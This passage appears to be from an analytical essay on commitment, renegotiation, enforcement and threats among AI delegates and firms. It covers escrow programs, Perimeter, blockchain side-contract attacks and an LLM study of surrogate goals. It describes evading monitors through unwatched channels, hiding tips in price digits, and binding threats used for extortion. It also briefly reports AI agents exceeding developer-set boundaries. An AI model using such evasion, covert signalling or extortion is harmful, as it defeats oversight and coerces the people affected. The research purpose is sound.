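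The aquarium might instead demand a private refund of 14 before using the option. The vendor can refuse, because the aquarium would still gain 7 by paying the full price. But if the contract covered only this unit, the aquarium could evade the program by letting the key expire and offering the vendor a new binding option on a second unit for 11. The vendor would earn another 3 by adapting that unit, and the aquarium would gain 11 instead of 7. A vendor that expected this would not adapt the first unit. The ban therefore has to cover later units too, including any the vendor might sell through another company.

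A rigid ban also blocks changes that both parties want for good reasons. If a flood closes the road, the aquarium may be glad to extend the deadline. The program could accept a later date if both sides sign, while refusing any price below 15. This rule needs no judgement, but it would block a fair reduction for a damaged unit. Someone would have to decide whether the damage is real or the buyer is using it as an excuse before allowing that reduction.

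### Changing a delegate's incentives in secret

Renegotiation can also undermine strategic delegation and other contracts meant to influence an outsider. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) studies a firm that makes a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market.

In a simplified example, the contract requires the firm to pay its workers 6 if it cuts output. A competitor that enters loses 4 if the firm keeps output high and earns 3 if the firm cuts output. Cutting output after entry would raise the firm's own profit by either 1 or 5, depending on its costs. The penalty exceeds both gains, so the firm would keep output high and the competitor should stay out.

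Once the competitor has entered, however, the contract only prevents the firm from making a profitable change. If both sides know that cutting output is worth 5 to the firm, the workers can waive the penalty in return for 2.5, and both gain. They can make a similar deal if it is worth 1. The competitor foresees this and enters. Dewatripont found that when the firm and its workers have the same information, a contract they can renegotiate is useless for keeping competitors out.

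Private information can preserve the commitment. Suppose only the firm knows whether the change is worth 1 or 5, each is equally likely, and the workers can make one offer. If they ask for slightly less than 5, the firm agrees half the time and they receive about 2.5 on average. If they ask for slightly less than 1, the firm always agrees, but they receive only about 1. They therefore ask for nearly 5. Half the time the firm refuses and keeps output high, so the competitor expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5 from entering and stays out. The commitment is weaker if the workers can make a lower offer after a refusal, since they can then infer that the change is worth only 1.

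Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this kind of commitment needs some obstacle to renegotiation. The contract influences an outsider by making a player respond in a way that lowers the combined payoff of the player and the third party. If the outsider tests that response, the two can cancel the contract and share the gain. If they can easily do this, the contract has no strategic effect.

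In one of their examples, the obstacle to renegotiation is that the third party cannot see what the proposer offered. The responder gains 1 from a low offer, 3 from a high offer and nothing if she refuses. She agrees to pay the third party 1 if she accepts an offer and nothing if she refuses. A low offer then leaves her with nothing either way, so she is willing to refuse it. After a low offer, she could offer the third party 0.5 to let her accept it and keep 0.5 for herself. But he turns her down because the offer might have been high, in which case he is already due 1. The proposer can foresee this and makes the high offer. The same obstacle does not prevent renegotiation in their second example, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

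A principal might announce a delegate's contract publicly and then change it in secret. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied this case with agents who have private information and act at the same time. They found that the announcement can still commit the principal to some extent. Whether it does depends on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and on whether a rival's action directly helps or harms the principal. An announcement that works among firms that compete on price may therefore fail among firms that compete on quantity.

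The owner of an AI delegate may not need anyone's consent to change its instructions, whereas a union has to agree to new terms and may hold out for more money. The mill's owner can edit her delegate's instructions and so remove the commission that made its promise credible. Unless the bakery can detect the edit, the published commission gives it no more assurance than a contract it has never seen.

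The mill could have another company host the delegate and reject any new instructions the bakery has not signed. Checking two signatures needs very little competence, and the bakery has a good reason to withhold its own. But the bakery is protected only while it can realistically refuse to sign. If the bakery has already dropped its other suppliers, the mill may be able to demand its signature along with the higher price.

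Leskelä also discusses commitments that do not rely on a contract, such as a company's irreversible investment in specialised assets, which a new agreement cannot undo. However, adapting the treatment unit was also an irreversible investment, and it would have left the vendor at the buyer's mercy. Such an investment shows that a party wants the deal to succeed, but it can also weaken that party's position in later bargaining.

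### One ledger or many channels

The mill may still defeat the agreement without changing its delegate's instructions. How easily a party can do this depends on what it has promised. The bakery's promise to pay €4,000 by Friday, for example, differs in this respect from the mill's promise, in return for a yearly fee, not to help a rival bakery across the street.

An enforcer can check the first promise by looking only at the ledger that records the payment. The bakery wants to show that it has paid, so it will supply the evidence itself. If no payment appears by the deadline, the enforcer knows the bakery has failed to pay and doesn't need to know why.

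The mill can break the second promise in many ways. It could sell flour to the rival through a wholesaler, lend it a lorry, pass on a recipe, recommend it to a bank or warn it that wheat prices are about to rise. It could also harm the first bakery by delivering its flour slightly late. Many of these actions would otherwise be innocent. A dishonest mill will try to hide any help it gave, and even an honest mill has no receipt to prove that it gave none.

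Leskelä has another strong argument for her presumption about enforcement. She argues that even a reliable and easily understood device "doesn't remove the intelligent agent from the equation", because the agent may arrange its surroundings so it can still cheat. Before signing, the mill might set up a subsidiary with standing orders to supply the rival. It could then do nothing suspicious for the rest of the year. To catch it, an enforcer would have to think of this possibility and know what the mill did before the agreement began.

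Watching most channels may not be enough. An enforcer that watches 99 of 100 channels has a 99% chance of catching the mill if the mill picks a channel at random, but no chance if the mill knows which channel is unwatched. The enforcer has the harder task here because it must find every gap and the mill needs only one, whereas proof-carrying contracts leave the harder task, finding a proof, to the agent that wants to act.

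Watching more channels also produces more false alarms. Suppose an enforcer watches 100 channels, each with an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest mill during the year. If the enforcer penalises the mill after any alarm, it will wrongly penalise an honest mill about 63% of the time. Even if it caught every breach, it would be only 1.6 times as likely to penalise a dishonest mill as an honest one. The earlier calculation of acceptable arbiter error showed that the flour deal needs a ratio of at least two, so no deposit could support an agreement as tempting to break as that one. The enforcer has to tell a favour from ordinary business, which requires understanding many kinds of business.

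A broad promise may therefore require a broadly competent enforcer. The number of channels matters more than whether the promise requires or forbids an action. A delegate's promise not to spend more than €2,000 from one account is easy to check at that account, but a promise to do everything possible to promote the bakery's bread is hard to check.

### Three ways to make a broad promise easier to enforce

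One way to prevent evasion is to make all relevant actions pass through a single controlled point. The Airlock works like this, and Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the agent inside it has no other way to act. A mill's delegate that can sell flour only through the Airlock cannot make a secret sale to the rival, but the mill's owner can still telephone the rival herself. If the principal is an AI system, the controlled point would have to cover every copy of that system and every other agent working for it. In tests in 2026, AI agents acted beyond the boundaries their developers had set, so nobody can take isolation for granted.

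A delegate can give a rival forbidden help even through permitted actions. For example, if it publishes 100 prices a day and freely chooses the last digit of each, it could use those digits to send the rival ten ten-digit telephone numbers. A simple program can prevent this by rounding every price, but it cannot so easily check an email about next month's deliveries for a hidden tip. With a controlled point, the enforcer knows where to look, but if the promise is not to "help" a rival, somebody still has to decide what counts as help.

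The parties can avoid some of this judgement by narrowing the promise. The mill might promise only that it will not ship flour to three named addresses, which an enforcer can check against delivery records. If the mill can produce 50 tonnes a month, the bakery could instead contract to buy all 50. The enforcer then only has to count what arrives at the bakery, as long as the mill cannot secretly produce more.

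The narrower promise may also be worth less. If most of the rival's advantage would come from cheap flour, the bakery loses little by leaving other kinds of help out of the promise. But if the mill can easily send the rival recipes and customers instead, the bakery may pay a yearly fee and gain almost nothing. The parties need to understand the trade well enough to choose which kind of help to prohibit before they sign, and a capable mill may later find another kind that neither considered.

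Collateral, such as a large deposit, raises the penalty for a discovered breach but does not help the enforcer discover one, so no deposit will deter a mill that has found a channel nobody watches. If a breach earns the mill 2 and the enforcer never penalises an honest mill, deterring the breach requires a deposit of at least 20 when the chance of detection is 10%, and at least 200 when it is 1%.

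Collateral can also depend on results instead of detected breaches. Suppose that helping the rival would earn the mill 2 and cost the bakery 15 in profit. If the mill received 20% of the bakery's profit, helping the rival would reduce its share by 3, more than the 2 it would earn, whichever channel it used. The enforcer would only have to read the bakery's accounts and transfer the mill's share, without needing to know about the wholesaler, the recipe or the subsidiary.

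This arrangement has its own problems. The bakery's profit may fall because people eat less bread, and an honest mill would want compensation for that risk. The bakery might hide some of its profit. The mill could also offset its stake by buying shares in the rival, perhaps under another name, and if it promised not to, it would again have many ways to break the promise.

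## Committing to threats

The mill's promise not to help a rival is hard to enforce because the mill can break it in many ways. A threat against the bakery can be much simpler. Suppose the mill has a copy of the bakery's secret recipes. It gives them to a program that will publish them at noon on Friday unless the bakery has paid €1,000, and the mill cannot stop the program. Publication would cost the bakery €5,000 in lost business. It would also cost the mill €200, because the bakery would buy less flour, so the mill would not publish if it still had a choice. A bakery that understands that the mill has no choice does better to pay.

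Like the escrow program for the flour, this program only has to read a clock and a balance. Nobody has to test flour or decide whether a flood excuses a late payment. The mill sets the terms alone, without negotiating or getting the bakery's signature. The terms can also be cruder than those of a trade. A badly chosen price costs one of the firms money on every order, but threatening ten times more harm than necessary matters less, because the mill never has to carry out a threat that works.

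Leskelä writes that simple automatic mechanisms are well suited to destructive threats but might not be able to represent complex voluntary trades. She also observes that trade has an advantage, because many ways of proving one's intentions require work from the other side, such as examining a delegate's code and training. A buyer who wants flour has a reason to do that work, but the target of a threat can refuse to look. The threatener may have bound itself anyway, but Leskelä calls this unwise, since it may then have to do something that harms itself for no gain. Human institutions also favour cooperation. She notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that binds him to kill his hostages.

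Refusing to look works best against a threat that depends on a complicated delegate that experts might need weeks to examine. It works less well against the recipe program, because if the mill puts a page of readable code on a public ledger, the bakery may understand the threat before deciding whether to look.

### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the best-known machine for automatic retaliation, Perimeter, which some people called Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure a nuclear counterattack even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

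Much of the public account comes from former Soviet officers. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces. In this account, which HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* largely repeats, the system worked as follows:

1. A senior official switched it on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
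3. If they found any, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff. If the links worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it assumed that surviving leaders could order a counterattack themselves, and shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.
5. If the people in the bunker decided to launch, command rockets took off and transmitted launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

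Accounts differ on how much the humans decided. An account on Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, describes three or four duty officers with a checklist: the switch was on, the lines to the leadership were dead, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. It adds that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version but dropped it as too risky. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes a system that could order a launch automatically or semi-automatically, depending on its setting. In a 1995 interview, Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Soviet leadership on the defence industry, described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command rockets.

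The disagreement matters because a threat that a crew must carry out is credible only if an attacker believes the crew would launch. With their leaders dead and their cities destroyed, the officers could gain nothing by launching, so an attacker might hope that they would refuse. A fully automatic system would remove that hope, but it would also remove the last chance for someone to notice a mistake.

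The system's later status is also uncertain. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Thompson also quotes the arms expert Pavel Podvig, who called the system "just another cog in the machine".

### A threat that nobody has heard of

The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter. According to IEEE Spectrum, it has been an open secret since 1993, eight years after it came into service. Even in 2009, when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

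A threat can't deter an attacker that doesn't know about it. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a first strike that met no response and lose 100 from one that did. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in eleven. An attacker that knows about a reliable retaliation machine will not attack, but one that doesn't know, and thinks the chance is 5%, expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and attacks. The machine then retaliates as its builders intended, and both countries are worse off. Leskelä, who calls the Soviet silence "inexplicable", says it made the system less predictable to outsiders.

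The Soviets may have had a reason to keep Perimeter secret. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources say the Soviets built the system to restrain themselves. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar warning and fears losing his missiles may launch them at once. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because the country would still be able to strike back if the warning was real. For that purpose, only Soviet leaders needed to know about the system. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from former insiders speaking decades later, and the system could also have deterred an attack if the government had disclosed it.

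### Choosing the trigger

Waiting for explosions also makes the trigger more reliable, since a nuclear explosion at home is much easier to confirm than a distant launch. On 26 September 1983, a separate Soviet system, which used satellites to give early warning of attacks, wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles and ground radar showed nothing. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

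A program that retaliated whenever the satellites reported a launch would have reliably carried out its threat, but it would have started a nuclear war over Petrov's false alarm. Petrov used knowledge of how wars start that nobody had built into the satellites. The false alarm would not have met Perimeter's reported conditions either, because no bomb had exploded and the lines to Moscow still worked.

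Adding conditions reduces false alarms less when the conditions tend to fail together. Suppose the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly reporting an explosion, and the communication lines are down 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, both conditions hold by mistake about once in 100,000 years. But an accident at a weapons depot could shake the ground, release radiation and cut the lines. If half of the false reports come from accidents like this, both conditions hold by mistake about once in 2,000 years. Whoever chooses the conditions has to foresee such links, even though the finished device only compares a few readings.

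Leskelä cites near-launches caused by weather anomalies for the same reason, and adds that good trigger conditions require understanding the other players. This understanding may be harder to achieve among AI systems that differ from one another more than nations do. A simple threat takes less effort to enforce, but an error in its design can do far more damage than an error that makes an escrow program refund €4,000.

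### Committing first on a blockchain

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies what happens when players can deploy smart contracts to act for them during a game. It represents the game as a tree whose branches are possible moves. A contract cuts off some of its owner's later branches, and everyone can see which ones remain.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, give an example. Bob has a coin that he can keep or give to Alice. Alice then decides whether to set off a bomb that would be disastrous for both. If the bomb doesn't go off, whoever has the coin gets 1 and the other gets 0. Without contracts, Bob keeps the coin because he knows Alice would not set off the bomb over it. But suppose Alice first deploys a contract that sets off the bomb unless she gets the coin. Bob now has to choose between 0 and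 disaster, so he gives her the coin. The contract contains only one condition and one act, and Bob never agreed to it.

The order of commitment decides who benefits. If Bob first deploys a contract that makes him keep the coin whatever happens, Alice can only harm herself by tying the bomb to whether he gives it to her. A first contract can also depend on the second. For example, Alice's contract could set off the bomb if Bob deploys any contract that stops him from giving her the coin. A blockchain at least puts the contracts in a definite order. Without one, two AI systems might each bind themselves to demand 60% of the same resource before either has seen the other's commitment.

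Working out the best contract is sometimes much harder than carrying it out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for games with two contracts in which everyone can see all earlier moves. When some moves are hidden, even with one contract and three players, the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. These results concern the hardest cases, though, and an extortionist may settle for a threat that is good enough.

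### An attack on an escrow contract

Commitment can also break an agreement that looks secure on its own. Landis and Schwartzbach examine an escrow contract for digital goods in which the seller publishes a fingerprint of the file and both sides leave a deposit. After the seller sends the file, the buyer accepts or rejects it. If the buyer rejects it, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint, and the buyer loses the deposit if they match.

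Suppose the file is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 4 and the deposit is 3. An honest purchase earns the buyer 10 − 4 = 6. The seller now deploys a second contract that will send the file only if the buyer is already bound to reject it. If the buyer agrees, it gets the file but loses the deposit as well as the price, earning 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, whereas it gets no file and earns nothing if it refuses. The buyer therefore binds itself to make a false complaint.

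The attack works only because the buyer can commit as well. If only the seller could deploy contracts, it would have to send the file before the buyer made a decision, and the buyer would then accept it. Being able to make binding promises can therefore expose an agent to demands that it make harmful ones. The seller earns nothing extra from this attack, so the attack depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that a player with equally good options picks the one that is worse for others.

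A different escrow contract resists the attack. It sends disputes to an arbiter that is right more than half the time, and both sides must put down a deposit when they disagree. This arbiter might rule against the seller on a false complaint, so the seller has no reason to provoke one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the honest outcome holds whichever side commits first, so careful design can block at least some of these threats.

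### Giving a delegate something harmless to protect

A principal can also try to make threats against its delegate less damaging. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed doing this with surrogate goals, which make a delegate care about preventing some outcome that does not matter to its principal. Others can then threaten that outcome instead of something the principal values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his delegate to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own as about those advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and the delegate is just as likely to give in to it.

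Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $400, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his delegate gives in 70% of the time. Under the original threat, Bob loses 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 1,000 = $580 on average. If Alice threatens to burn her money instead, he loses only $280 on average, while her chance of success and her average cost of $30 stay the same. A delegate that never gave in would keep Bob in the market, but it would take away Alice's gains and might leave Bob with the advertisements.

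With surrogate goals, both threats are equally good for Alice, so she has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat or to make the effort to check that the delegate really cares about burned money. Bob could give her a reason by making his delegate slightly less likely to give in to threats against his real interests, but this could backfire if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal. Surrogate goals might also encourage more threats, because a rival who would hesitate to ruin Bob's reputation, or who fears a lawsuit, may feel free to burn her own banknotes.

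### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) apply to games in general in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the delegates would otherwise have played, so the principals do not need to predict or agree on what would have happened.

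In the example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
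| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives raise one. Each then chooses whether to demand or yield. If both demand, the countries go to war and each loses 3.

The two parliaments can instead tell their representatives to come without armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives now face the same numbers as in the game with armies, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert unarmed, and each country actually gets 1. All other results stay the same. If each representative demands a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

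This works only if the new instructions are visible, binding and conditional on each other. A country that disarmed alone would get −5 while its neighbour got 5. As with any strategic delegation, each side must already have reason to believe the other's instructions, so a safe Pareto improvement depends on an existing ability to commit. The argument also assumes that delegates treat two games with the same structure in the same way, even though one of them contains a fictitious war.

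Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe a way to reduce the need to inspect a delegate's internal workings. The delegates play a symbolic game, such as writing words on paper, and the principals commit in advance to a real action for each result. Outsiders can then check the actions without knowing what a delegate values.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends this method to payments between the players. In a game of chicken, two players lose 9 each if both dare and get 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, but would never do so voluntarily, because conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing.

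Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", a lottery makes them dare for real with a probability of 5 in 12 and otherwise makes both swerve, so each loses only 2 on average. If they write anything else, the second player concedes and the first shares the 8 with it, which leaves them with 5 and 3, 3 and 5, or 4 and 4. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same reasons as before for choosing one word over the other, but no result is worse for anyone. The enforcer only has to run a lottery, carry out moves and transfer money.

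Payments of this kind cannot help the two countries, because three of the four outcomes with armies already give them a combined payoff of 2, the most they can get together. The same paper shows that bets with an outside party, which work like insurance, make safe improvements possible in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies. To use such a bet here, the enforcer would also have to find an outsider willing to take it.

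### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its business directory. Each scenario has an ordinary threat (such as spreading damaging rumours), a surrogate threat (to burn the same amount of money) and a pointless threat (such as spending it on pineapple pizzas). The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers normally sampled 20 answers per threat.

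They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure had a model decide whether a message contained a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat if it did, and then respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
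- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its prompt shows that the threat is harmless to its principal. In the last step, the model receives only the translated threat.

The main measure was the squared difference between how often a model originally gave in to an ordinary threat and how often it gave in to the matching surrogate threat after the change. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of that model's 101 scenarios.

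The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because a delegate should not start protecting banknotes in every situation. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they did not. Fine-tuning, which had best matched the desired response to threats, changed them by about 9 points.

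The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt lowered some of Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. It also made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. None of the methods changed the models' agreement with such statements by much.

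These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. The task was also easier than real bargaining. Every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real target might run its own advertisements in reply, and it isn't clear what response to burned money would match that. No threatener in the study had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so the results concern the delegate's behaviour and not its credibility.

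### Whether threats will come first

A few lines of code can bind an AI agent to a threat, but the proof-carrying travel contract needs a model of every tool, a proof checker and an expert on hotels. If simple commitment devices come first, AI agents may be able to threaten one another convincingly before they can make complex agreements. Surrogate goals do little to reverse this order, because the target's delegate has to recognise a threat in ordinary language and translate it, which takes more understanding than the recipe program needs to carry one out.

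There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. Simple trades are as easy to automate as simple threats, and the escrow program for flour needs no more competence than the recipe program. A threatener also needs control over something harmful. Many programs control only their owner's money, and threatening to burn it would work only on a delegate with a surrogate goal.

Extortion also depends on a promise. The bakery will pay €1,000 only if it expects the demands to stop, but the mill might keep another copy of the recipes and return the following week. A bakery that expected five further demands of the same size would lose €6,000 by paying and €5,000 by refusing, so it would refuse the first one. To prevent this, the mill would have to promise never to threaten the bakery again, and there are many ways to break such a broad promise.

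The target of a threat can also commit. The bakery might keep its money with a program that releases it only in exchange for warehouse receipts. If the mill can see this before it makes its threat, it has nothing to gain from threatening. If the mill has already committed to its threat, the defence fails and both firms lose. The defence also fails if the bakery's owner can get the ransom money elsewhere.

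A shared enforcer could refuse to support any threats. Leskelä hopes that an arbitrator for AI systems would include some minimal rules against aggression, since extortion reduces what the participants can expect to gain overall. Such rules would stop threats that are credible only with the arbitrator's help, but the recipe program does not need that help. A platform that hosts such programs could ban them, but it would have to tell extortion from an ordinary penalty clause. A program that reads only a clock and a balance would have trouble distinguishing "pay by Friday or lose your deposit" from "pay by Friday or we publish your recipes".
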